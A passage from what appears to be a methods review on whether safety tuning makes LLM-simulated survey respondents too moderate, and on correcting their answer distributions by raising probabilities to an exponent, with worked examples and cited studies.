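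The table shows both effects on the woman from Ohio and on an invented second persona who trusts the government more. The last column assumes that c equals β, so training squares each probability before rescaling.

| Persona | Before training | Lower reward for strong answers | Higher reward for typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman from Ohio | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.78, 0.02 |
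| More trusting persona | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.53, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |

The two kinds of training are almost impossible to tell apart for the woman from Ohio, but they have opposite effects on the second persona. A penalty on strong answers makes "only some" the most likely answer, while a preference for typical answers makes "a great deal" more likely than before. A test of the safety explanation therefore needs some personas whose most likely answer before tuning is a strong one.

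There are theoretical reasons to expect preference training to narrow the range of a model's answers. Shapira and colleagues cite work showing that standard preference training favors dominant preferences, and that preserving the full range would take an extra term that rewards variety. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) similarly explain that text prediction heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people write. Preference training, they say, penalizes low-reward replies but hardly penalizes a model for leaving out some of the acceptable ones.

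However, the formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. The rewards also apply mostly to whole replies in conversations, and nobody outside the developer knows whether a persona's answer of "hardly any" would earn a reward, or how large it would be. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the effect.

### What a before-and-after comparison can isolate

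The natural test is to give a base model and its tuned version the same personas, questions and answer options, extract their answers by the same method, and compare both with real people's answers. In the invented example from the previous section, 30 percent of real respondents chose one of the two end options, compared with 8 percent of a simulated sample with a pull to the middle. If 20 percent of the base model's simulated respondents chose an end option, 10 of the 22 missing percentage points were missing before tuning, and tuning removed the other 12.

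Even those 12 points would not all be due to safety training. Tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and to expect a chat format, and comparing the base and tuned versions does not separate these effects. Testing the model at several stages of tuning can narrow down the cause, but few developers publish the intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the European samples in the previous section, have no public base version, so outsiders cannot run either test.

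### Opinions about social groups

Lyman and colleagues compared six pairs of base and tuned open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. Their first experiment used 450 short prompts that gave a person's identity and attitude, for example a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and left the model to supply the person's opinion. GPT-4o coded the completions. Under an identical prompt, about 1 percent of the base models' completions contained moralizing remarks, compared with about 40 percent of the tuned models'.

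Adding an instruction not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant helped the tuned models stay in role, though almost a quarter of their completions still contained remarks from the assistant's point of view. The instruction also made refusals more common, at up to ten times the base models' rate of 2 percent.

The clearest change was in negative opinions. One third of the prompts described a person who disliked a group, and about one third of the base models' completions were negative about that group. Only about 9 percent of the tuned models' completions were negative, even with the added instruction. The tuned models also matched the stated attitude almost 20 percentage points less often. Both gaps were widest for dislike. When the prompt described a neutral attitude, the tuned models matched it slightly more often than the base models did.

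This looks like dampening, but Lyman and colleagues found almost no difference between base and tuned models in how often they gave an opinion or kept it consistent with the prompt when the groups were political parties. Some of the largest differences concerned people defined by their favorite color, even though that isn't a sensitive subject. Party identity matters more to most political polls than any other trait in the experiment, so this result weakens the case that safety training makes simulated partisans mild. However, the prompts stated what the person thought, which a model has to infer when it simulates a poll respondent.

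The second experiment was more like a survey and had human answers for comparison. Lyman and colleagues gave the models the ideology, party, social status, age and gender of 1,322 real Americans and asked for four words describing supporters of each party. They dropped one pair of models that could not do the task. Both kinds of model refused less than 0.1 percent of the time, although the same models had often refused in the first experiment.

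The base models' words were more negative than those in the human answers, and the tuned models' words were more positive. The tuned models also used fewer extreme words than the base models, which took them even further from the human answers. This is the most direct evidence on what makes the models' answers moderate, and it implies that the base models were already milder than people and that tuning made them milder still.

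Real respondents and base models both described Republicans in more negative and extreme terms than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced that difference. A developer might welcome the reduction, but a pollster who wants to know how voters see the two parties would not.

### Consensual and divided questions

*SimBench* is much broader, with 20 datasets covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and psychological questionnaires. Hu and colleagues scored each model on how closely its answer distribution matched the human one. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than an even spread of answers scores 0.

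The study compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models on questions grouped by how much people disagreed, measured by entropy as a share of its maximum. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of around 0.8, tuning lowered the score. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The invented public in the previous section, with 30 percent in the middle and 15 percent at each end, has an entropy of 0.98, well inside the range where tuning does harm.

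The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but this describes averages over groups of questions. Individual questions may follow the pattern much less closely.

Hu and colleagues also estimated two opposing effects of tuning. Narrower output lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, while tuning's other effects, which they think are mainly better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. On this estimate, switching to a base model to avoid the narrowing would usually lower scores overall. The exceptions are very divided questions and small models, since base versions tended to do better below about 10 billion parameters.

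Part of the 6.46-point difference may come from how Hu and colleagues read the answers. They used the base models' option probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did much better that way. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joseph Suh and others that found tuned models much worse than base models at predicting opinions without further training. The difference in methods may partly explain why the two results conflict.

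The *SimBench* score also ignores the order of the options. Moving 20 percent of the answers from "strongly agree" to "neutral" changes the score as much as moving them from "neutral" to "strongly agree", provided the distance from the human shares is the same. The results are good evidence that tuning makes answers too uniform on divided questions, but they don't show whether the answers become moderate.

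The goal of the tuning may matter more than whether a model was tuned at all. The Centaur models are Llama models that other researchers tuned to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments. They scored higher than the base Llama model and kept its ability to represent divided opinion. Ordinary tuning raised the score more, 16.56 compared with 8.54, but mainly by improving results on the consensual questions.

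Safety training discourages Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, and the five best models, all tuned, did worse than an even spread of answers on a questionnaire about it. Hu and colleagues connect this result to alignment filters. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, where the other four scored between 25 and 29, so a tuned model can sometimes simulate unwelcome views quite well.

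### A large comparison on strategic games

Shapira and colleagues made by far the largest comparison, with 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Instead of survey answers, they used 10,050 decisions by players in multi-round games, such as dividing a sum of money, deciding whether to trust a seller, or haggling over a price. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the history so far and read its probabilities for the available choices. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with what the players did.

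The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It still won about five times as often as the tuned model when both received the same prompt format, so the format did not cause its lead. Short personas that told the models to play a selfish or an emotional person also barely changed the result, so they did not remove the effect of tuning.

The tuned models predicted choices better in simpler situations, including 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, when players had no history to react to, but did worse from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions towards behavior that people approve of. This improves predictions when people behave as they are supposed to, but worsens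 them when people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges.

Only part of this transfers to surveys. A survey question has no earlier rounds, which makes it more like the settings in which the tuned models won. Correlation is also the wrong measure of dampening, because it would stay the same if every predicted probability moved halfway to 50 percent. The result does rule out the simple explanation that tuning damages a model's knowledge of people, because the tuned models would then have lost in every setting. A bias towards approved behavior could shift survey answers towards approved opinions as easily as towards the middle.

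### Neutral positions in a study of changing beliefs

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied moderate answers directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK how far they agreed with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, simulated each participant from a description of their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

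When the models had to guess a participant's first answer, all six produced too few strong opinions. When Pohl and colleagues supplied the real first answer, the second answers still contained too many neutral positions, with small exceptions for two models. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but in smaller steps. Setting the temperature to 0 or to 2 had no clear effect on whether the answers were biased in one direction.

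Pohl and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences might be responsible, so they ran the simulation on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family. They found no general trend in the simulation's accuracy as tuning progressed.

This counts against the idea that safety training is the main problem, but less strongly than it may seem, because the checkpoint test measured accuracy and not the share of neutral answers. If tuning makes a model both better at following the persona and more neutral, as the two opposing effects in *SimBench* would suggest, accuracy could stay flat while the answers became milder. Publishing the share of strong answers at each checkpoint would show whether this happened in this model family.

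### Guardrails and the labeling of texts

Rogers and Zhang studied a related kind of neutrality in models that label other people's writing. They had collected over 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo, and GPT-3.5 had labeled most of them neutral. Experts who reviewed the labels changed many from neutral to pro-Russian. Rogers and Zhang then gave the same task to four older open models (Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B), and all four also labeled most of the posts neutral.

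An earlier study ranked the four models by how often they refused prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. Llama refused most, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, and they ranked in the same order by how often they labeled posts neutral. This fits the safety explanation, but the differences in labeling were small. Falcon often completed the offensive prompts, so if guardrails were the main cause, it should have chosen neutral labels much less often than the others.

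The instructions may explain more than safety training does. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. A post reporting that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy fits that definition, though the experts considered it pro-Russian. The experts were also correcting a model's labels rather than labeling the posts from scratch. In any case, recognizing a one-sided post is a different skill from answering as a one-sided person would.

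### Other explanations for moderate answers

Some of the moderation in a model's answers may come from its training text. People with strong views do not write in proportion to their numbers, and a model may learn a typical opinion for each group from the text alone. The base models in Lyman and colleagues' second experiment chose mild words, which is evidence that some of the moderation arises before tuning. A correction that only reversed the safety training would not remove that portion.

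Answers predicted from a short description of a person tend to vary less than real answers, whatever the prediction method, because the description gives limited information. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* compared three language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that has no safety training, on a Taiwanese election survey. The standard deviation of the random forest's predictions averaged 72 percent of that of the real answers, and the language models' figures were between 67 and 85 percent. The language models were far less accurate than the random forest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, and the researchers tentatively mention safety-related hedging as a possible reason. But two of the three models gave answers to that question that varied more than the real ones, whereas hedging towards the middle would make them vary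 less. Removing refusal behavior had mixed results across the three models.

When a persona says little about a person, a model may choose the middle answer because it is the safest guess. Suppose that 40 percent of a group strongly agree, 40 percent strongly disagree and 20 percent are neutral. On a five-point scale, guessing "neutral" for everyone misses by 1.6 steps on average, while guessing either end misses by 2. The neutral guess has the smaller average error, but it makes the whole group look neutral when 80 percent hold strong views.

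Adding facts helps only if they are relevant. In the belief study, three of the models did about as well without the demographic and personality details, which were also only weakly related to how the real participants changed their minds. The participants' own first answers were much more useful. When given these answers, five of the six models showed no detectable bias in one direction, though the surplus of neutral answers remained. Thin personas can therefore explain only part of the moderation.

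**Question format.** In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the wording and answer options of Pew survey questions in ways known to affect people's answers. One change removed the middle option, which pushes people into the mild options on either side. This effect was larger in nearly all the preference-trained models than in the base Llama 2 models.

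Typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore, also tended to affect the tuned Llama 2 chat models more than the base models. Where these errors affected both kinds of model, the effect was on average 81 percent larger in the chat models. These models are old, but it is still true that if the base and tuned versions are given even slightly different questions, the format can produce a gap that looks like an effect of safety training.

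**Socially desirable answers.** People often give interviewers the answer that sounds best, and models may have learned this habit from human text, raters, or both. The habit produces moderate answers only where moderation sounds best. On theft or benefits fraud the approved answer is an extreme one, which fits the simulated Singaporeans who nearly all chose "never justifiable". Researchers can separate the two explanations because a penalty on strong answers should affect both ends of a scale, while a preference for approved answers should affect only the disreputable end.

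### How much safety training explains

Safety training probably causes some of the moderation. The evidence is strongest for hostile opinions about social groups, where tuning cut negative answers from about a third to 9 percent, and weak for attitudes tied to party identity. Base models can already be milder than people, and answers also stay too neutral for reasons unrelated to raters, so attributing all of the moderation in a political survey to safety training would be a mistake.

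None of these studies compared how often the same personas give strong answers on ordinary opinion scales before and after each stage of tuning, which would settle the question for survey work. Researchers who use open models can make this comparison with their own questions. Users of closed models have to treat the cause as unknown and choose a correction by how well the corrected answers match human data.

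## Applying an exponent to answer probabilities

Sharpening is the cheapest correction a researcher can try. It needs no training and no new prompts, only the model's answer probabilities and one number, the exponent α. If *p*ₖ is the model's probability for option *k*, the corrected probability is

*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ^α / Σ *p*ⱼ^α,

where the sum runs over all the options and makes the results add up to 1. The woman from Ohio had the answer distribution 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. With α = 2, the squares are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, their sum is 0.46, and dividing by it gives 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. With α = 1/2, the same steps give about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.19, which is flatter than the original.

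### Properties of the formula

Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves

*q*ᵢ / *q*ⱼ = (*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ)^α.

So the exponent acts on ratios. "Only some" was twice as likely as "a great deal" before sharpening with α = 2, and it is four times as likely afterwards. The other properties follow:

- With two options, the odds are raised to the power α, so their logarithm, the log-odds, is multiplied by α. With α = 2, a 60 percent probability (odds of 1.5) becomes 69 percent (odds of 2.25), and 90 percent becomes 98.8 percent.
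- The order of the options never changes, because a ratio above 1 stays above 1 under any positive exponent.
- Equal probabilities stay equal. A uniform distribution therefore stays uniform whatever the exponent, and an option with no probability never gains any.
- As α grows, the ratio of every other option to the mode shrinks towards zero, until only the mode is left. If two options tie for first place, they end up with half each.
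- Two exponents in a row multiply. Raising to 1/2 and then to 2 restores the original distribution.

As the exponent α increases, the probability of the second most likely answer can rise at first and then fall. If five options have probabilities of 45, 40, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the second rises to 43 percent at α = 2, as the three smallest shrink, and falls to 24 percent at α = 10.

The formula does not account for the order of the answer scale, so applying it can change the average answer. A distribution of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent over a five-point scale has a mean of 3.5, and squaring the probabilities raises it to 3.9. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that flattening tends to pull the mean towards the center of the scale while sharpening pulls it towards the mode, and that either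 can make the simulation less accurate.

### The exponent and temperature

A language model computes a score *z*ₖ for each possible token and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(*z*ₖ). At temperature T, it uses exp(*z*ₖ/T) instead. Since exp(*z*ₖ/T) is exp(*z*ₖ) raised to the power 1/T, the new probability is proportional to *p*ₖ^(1/T), so the exponent α equals 1/T. For example, a temperature of 0.5 gives an exponent of 2.

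Machine-learning researchers have long used the same operation, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfident or underconfident classifiers. They choose the T that makes the rescaled probabilities best fit a set of cases with known answers. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling cannot affect a classifier's accuracy, because the top option stays the same.

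The equation α = 1/T holds exactly only if the answer is a single token, like the digits in the Ohio prompt. For longer answers, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature and applying an exponent to whole answers give different results. Temperature works on one token at a time, so it raises the total probability of all answers that begin with the same token to the power α, whereas an exponent on whole answers raises each answer's probability separately.

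Squaring the probabilities of whole answers can make neutral survey answers more common even when lowering the temperature makes them less common. Suppose a persona would say "strongly agree" with probability 0.30, "strongly disagree" with probability 0.30 and "neutral" with probability 0.40, and that each word is one token. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "neutral" to 47 percent. Temperature 0.5 instead applies the squaring to each token. The first token is either "strongly" (0.60) or "neutral" (0.40), so "neutral" falls to 31 percent. Merging the two strong options into one before squaring also gives 31 percent, so the result depends on how finely a questionnaire divides its scale as well.

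Temperature may also make little difference in practice. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test of six temperatures from 0 to 1.5 on five models playing survey respondents. Any effect of temperature on the simulated respondents' psychometric score was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With only 30 respondents per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but one would also expect a null result from personas that are already nearly certain of their answers.

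### Three cases on a five-point scale

In the following invented cases, every persona in a group has the same answer distribution, so the topline equals that distribution. The researcher applies α = 2 in each case. In the first two cases, the true shares are 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 percent, so the public is divided and 60 percent hold strong opinions.

| What happened to the model's answers | Model, % | After squaring, % | End share before and after |
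|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened by a square root | 25, 18, 14, 18, 25 | 30, 15, 10, 15, 30 | 50%, then 60% |
| Both end options cut to a third of their weight | 17, 25, 17, 25, 17 | 13, 30, 13, 30, 13 | 33%, then 27% |
| Concentrated on the middle option | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 4, 15, 62, 15, 4 | 20%, then 8% |

In the first case, the distorted shares are the square roots of the true shares, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Squaring them and rescaling again recovers the true shares exactly, including the end share of 60 percent. If safety training distorted answers this way, sharpening would be the right remedy.

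The second case has the same public, but the model gives each strong answer a third of its proper weight. This is the fixed penalty that the previous section derived from a lower reward for strong answers. The two moderate options now lead, so squaring favors them, and the strong answers drop from 33 to 27 percent when they should rise to 60. As the exponent increases, the strong answers' share falls further, and the simulated public approaches an even split between the two moderate answers.

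The first two cases look alike on the measures a researcher would probably check first. Both have too few strong answers and an entropy of 2.29 bits, compared with 2.20 for the true shares. After squaring, the entropy in the second case is also 2.20 bits. A researcher who chose the exponent by matching the entropy would therefore think the correction had worked, although the answers are now further from the true shares. A researcher can tell the cases apart by the most probable options, which are the strong ones in the first case and the moderate ones in the second.

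In the third case the middle option is already the most likely, and squaring raises its probability from 40 to 62 percent. Real models produce this pattern too. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy 57 personal care products. The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most real consumers answered 4 or 5. No exponent above 1 could have moved the models' answers off the middle option.

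### When recovery is exact

Sharpening worked in the first case because the model's probabilities were proportional to the true shares raised to a power. If that power is γ, an exponent of α = 1/γ restores the true shares. A researcher who has human data can check for this relationship by plotting the logarithm of the model's probability for each option against the logarithm of the human share. Exact recovery is possible only if all the points lie on one rising straight line, whose slope is γ. In the first case the slope is 1/2. In the second case the points do not rise steadily, because the options with the largest human share are among those with the lowest model probabilities.

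Questions with two options always pass this test as long as the model gives the more popular option the higher probability, because a straight line fits any two points. If 85 percent of respondents chose an option and the model gave it a probability of 60 percent, an exponent of about 4.3 corrects the error exactly, whatever caused it. A good fit on a yes-or-no question is therefore not evidence that the model flattened the probabilities. The test needs at least three options, and it is stronger if the same exponent also works for other questions.

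Sharpening does not correct a penalty on strong answers, because it amplifies the penalty too. If the penalty factor is *w*, the model's probabilities are proportional to *w* · *p*ₖ for strong options and *p*ₖ for the rest. Raising them to the power α turns the factor into *w*^α, so with α = 2, the penalty of 1/3 becomes 1/9. Sharpening also widens the true gap between a popular strong option and a less popular moderate one, but in the second case the penalty is larger than the gap.

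With a weaker penalty, the end options can stay ahead, and an exponent then raises their share. If they keep two thirds of their weight, the model's distribution is 25, 19, 12.5, 19 and 25 percent, and squaring it gives 30, 17, 7, 17 and 30. The end share rises from 50 to 59 percent, very close to the truth, though the middle option is now too small. In this example, the end options lose their lead when they keep less than half their weight. An exponent can therefore partly replace the proper correction if the penalty is mild and the public already holds strong opinions. It helps least when the penalty is severe, which is when researchers would most want it.

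The proper way to correct for a penalty is to reweight the options, as with the woman from Ohio. In the second case, multiplying the probabilities of both end options by 3 and rescaling gives exactly 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30.

Some existing corrections already weight each option separately. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes models that strongly preferred labels such as "very important" and gave almost no probability to some labels containing "rather", whatever the question was about. The paper's correction measures how likely a model is to choose each label with no question attached, then uses Bayes' rule to reduce the influence of that preference. Because the favored label was a strong answer, there was no shortage of strong answers for sharpening to correct, and sharpening could have increased the bias.

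Abels and colleagues combine an exponent with a weight of exp(β*r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the option's position on the scale, and choose β to keep the mean fixed. Because this weight rises or falls steadily across the scale, it could not by itself raise the probabilities of both end options above that of the middle option. That would require a weight that grows with distance from the middle.

### Extremized forecasts

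The exponent has a longer history in forecasting than in survey research. When several people estimate the probability of an event, their average tends to be too close to 0.5. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes the usual remedy, extremizing, which moves the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) traces one version of this practice to a 1978 paper by Karmarkar.

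Applying an exponent to an average forecast can be justified because it makes up for evidence that the forecasters do not share. For example, two forecasters start out thinking that an event has a 50 percent chance. Each then finds a separate, independent piece of evidence and raises the estimate to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. The average of the two forecasts is only 70 percent, but an exponent of 2 raises it to the same 84 percent. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70 percent would already be right and the correct exponent would be 1.

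The right amount of sharpening is hard to know in advance. *Combining Probability Forecasts* criticizes extremizing techniques as ad hoc because they repair an average that came from an unsuitable model. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) ask when forecasters should extremize an average and when they should do the reverse.

Extremizing is also where something close to the safety rationale appears in print. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system in which ten language-model agents search the news and estimate the probability of an event. They found that the models hedge towards 50 percent, for example by giving 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, and wrote that this bias was "likely stemming from" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their correction is the two-option form of sharpening,

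*q* = *p*^α / (*p*^α + (1 − *p*)^α),

with α = √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden so as not to fit it to their own test. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). On questions from a benchmark called ForecastBench, the correction lowered the error of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. An exponent fitted on a different set of questions achieved only 0.1104.

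That is an improvement, but it is weak evidence about the effects of training. Alur and colleagues did not compare tuned models with base models. They also applied the correction to forecasts by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, who had not been trained to please raters. An exponent of 1.72 worked best for those forecasts. Unshared evidence could explain why human and machine forecasts benefit from nearly the same correction.

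The two examples of hedging in Alur and colleagues' paper are also small. OpenAI's o3 lowered its estimate from 98 to 97 percent that a swimming record would stand through the next month, and from 62 to 60 percent that a bond index would rise. An exponent of √3 would not correct the larger error they describe either, since it moves a forecast of 0.6 only to 0.67.

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested the same correction on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The correction made the forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 1.7 percent, and made related forecasts less consistent with each other. For example, if three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, sharpening each as a separate yes-or-no question with α = √3 gives 50, 19 and 8 percent, which add up to only 77. Survey researchers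 can avoid this problem by sharpening all the options of a question together.

### Power sampling in reasoning tasks

Sharpening can also make language models better at mathematics and programming. Karan and Du proposed power sampling, which needs no further training or answer key. It draws a whole solution with a probability proportional to the model's probability for it raised to the power α. Computing these probabilities for every possible solution would take far too long, so the method starts from one solution, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and accepts or rejects each new version according to how its probability compares with that of the old one.

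In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the idea. A small Qwen model specialized in mathematics solved 49.6 percent of 500 mathematics problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at a low temperature and 74.8 percent with power sampling at α = 4.

Xiao and colleagues also worked out when sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that the sampled solution is correct. As α increases, P changes at the rate

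dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct solutions minus that of the incorrect ones, both weighted by the current sharpened distribution. Sharpening helps if the model tends to find correct solutions more probable than incorrect ones, and hurts if the reverse is true. On mathematics problems this is often a good bet, because many different mistakes compete with a few correct solutions.

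No single exponent was best for every problem. Xiao and colleagues tried five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 of the problems. The model did best on one problem at α = 16, but already solved another every time at α = 2. Averaged over the 20 problems, α = 2 came closer to the best achievable result than the original method's α = 4. Sharpening also helped less with a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Low temperature reduced that model's score from 49.2 to 41.2 percent, and power sampling with α = 4 left it almost unchanged at 49.4 percent. This may be because its training had already sharpened its answers, as a preference for typical replies would do in a safety-tuned model.

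### Why opinions are different

The formula for dP/dα follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any group of answers, including strong ones. Let P be the probability of a strong answer and δ the average log-probability of the strong answers minus that of the others. An exponent slightly above 1 then increases the share of strong answers exactly when δ is positive, that is, when the model already favors them on average. In the second worked case, δ is negative, so such an exponent reduces their share.

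The same condition has a different meaning for a survey. A mathematics problem has a right answer, so removing probability from the other answers can only help. But a survey measures what share of people hold each view. If 60 percent of a group support a policy and the model gives each member a 60 percent probability of supporting it, the topline is exactly right. Squaring the probabilities raises it to 69 percent, because the correction treats some of the other 40 percent's opinions as errors.

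The reason for extremizing forecasts does not apply to survey answers either. The forecasters in the earlier example had separate evidence about one event, so it made sense to infer a more confident forecast than their average. But if a hundred voters split 60 to 40, their votes are not partial evidence for a unanimous verdict.

Sharpening can help a researcher who only wants to predict each respondent's answer, if the model's most probable answers are usually right. But over-concentrating the answers tends to raise match rates, as the GPT-4 and Llama results on immigration showed.

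### Where the safety rationale comes from

There appears to be no published work that proposes an exponent specifically to restore strong opinions that safety training has removed from simulated respondents, so this use of sharpening is an untested hypothesis. AIA Forecaster comes closest, but its argument assumes that caution flattens the probabilities, spreading them evenly across the options. This is true of a yes-or-no forecast, where a cautious forecaster says 50 percent. On a five-point opinion scale, however, the cautious answer is an option of its own, such as "neither agree nor disagree", and a model can be almost certain of it. An exponent above 1 corrects flattening but not this pull to the middle.

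Documented uses of the exponent in simulated surveys have aims other than restoring missing opinions. Bang and colleagues sharpen strongly, with a temperature of 0.15 (an exponent of about 6.7), so that personas repeat their answers when asked again. At that setting, the woman from Ohio would say "only some" 99 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues convert written answers into ratings and include an exponent to control the spread, but leave it at 1. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) also converts written answers into ratings, and tunes the conversion with temperatures of 0.15 to 0.2, chosen for how well the resulting ratings performed in tests.

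Other researchers flatten the probabilities instead of sharpening them. Abels and colleagues found that their personas' answers varied much less than people's, so they needed an exponent below 1. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes models that put nearly all their probability on one answer to a test question, and softens their answers to match those of real pupils. In a simulation of how opinions spread, *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) divides log-odds by a fitted constant to correct a model's reading of how strongly a text supports a position.

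The before-and-after comparison described in the previous section could test the hypothesis on open models. A researcher would plot each answer's log probability after tuning against its log probability before tuning. If tuning flattens opinions by a power, the points for each question will lie close to a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1, and the exponent to use is one over the slope. If tuning penalizes strong answers, the points for the strong options will lie below the line through the others, and the size of the drop gives the weight needed to restore them.

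## Reading the probabilities and choosing the exponent

Sharpening simulated answers requires the model's answer probabilities and a value for the exponent α. The probabilities are worth checking first, because an exponent above 1 amplifies measurement errors as well as real preferences.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer distribution

Bang and colleagues' procedure is a good template. They turn off the model's written reasoning and read the probabilities of the option digits where the answer begins. Turning off the reasoning matters because it often determines the answer before the model writes the digit, and that digit then gets nearly all the probability.

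The next step is to add up the probabilities of the digits before rescaling them. Suppose the model's raw probabilities for the woman from Ohio are 0.27, 0.54 and 0.09, with the other 0.10 on other tokens. Rescaling gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Raw probabilities of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.001 give the same result, although the model would have answered with a digit only 1% of the time. Some of the missing probability may belong to the first word of a refusal, which rescaling removes. The problem is worst with open-ended questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) added up the probabilities that a small Llama model gave to real people's answers on the game show *Family Feud*, and the total was nearly always close to zero.

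Digits are also easier to handle than worded labels. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked models how a coin had landed and found that some had no single token for "tails". The probability of such a label is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model can also prefer a label for reasons unrelated to the question. All the models leaned towards "heads", and the base models kept giving it about 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt described a coin with a different bias.

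An option's position in the list also affects its probability, so the researcher should vary the order. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* used four orders for each four-option question, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the results. That takes four runs, whereas testing every possible order would take 24. Rotating an agree-disagree scale would put the options out of order, so the natural choice is to show the scale forwards and backwards.

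Averaging across the two answer orders should come before applying the exponent. Suppose a persona says yes with probability 0.80 when "yes" comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, and squaring the probabilities of yes and no, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises it to 0.69. Squaring and rescaling first gives 0.94 and 0.31, which average 0.62. This order widens the effect of position from 40 to 63 percentage points before the averaging can remove it.

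"Decision models", which came on the market in September and October 2026, return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had fourteen of them answer a 68-question workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees. The probabilities, averaged over the personas, came much closer to the human answer shares than single answers made by rounding each persona's mean answer to a whole number. Rounding a mean can create moderate answers by itself, since a persona with half its probability on 1 and half on 5 comes out as a 3.

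The method of turning probabilities into answers also affected the models' scores. The best decision model, Jev 1.13, scored 0.681 out of 1 for similarity to the human data with rounded means and 0.786 with the most probable answers, though most of that gain came from the noisiest part of the score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė advise choosing the method before scoring, since a researcher who tries several can pick the one that gives the best score, and the same advice applies to exponents.

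### When a model gives only answers

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so researchers usually estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports drawing ten answers at temperature 1 from such models.

Ten draws are too few to estimate the probability of rare answers. An option with a true probability of 5 percent will not appear in ten draws about 60 percent of the time, and a researcher needs 59 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An option that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, which stays zero under any positive exponent, so sharpening cannot recover a strong opinion that is missing from the draws.

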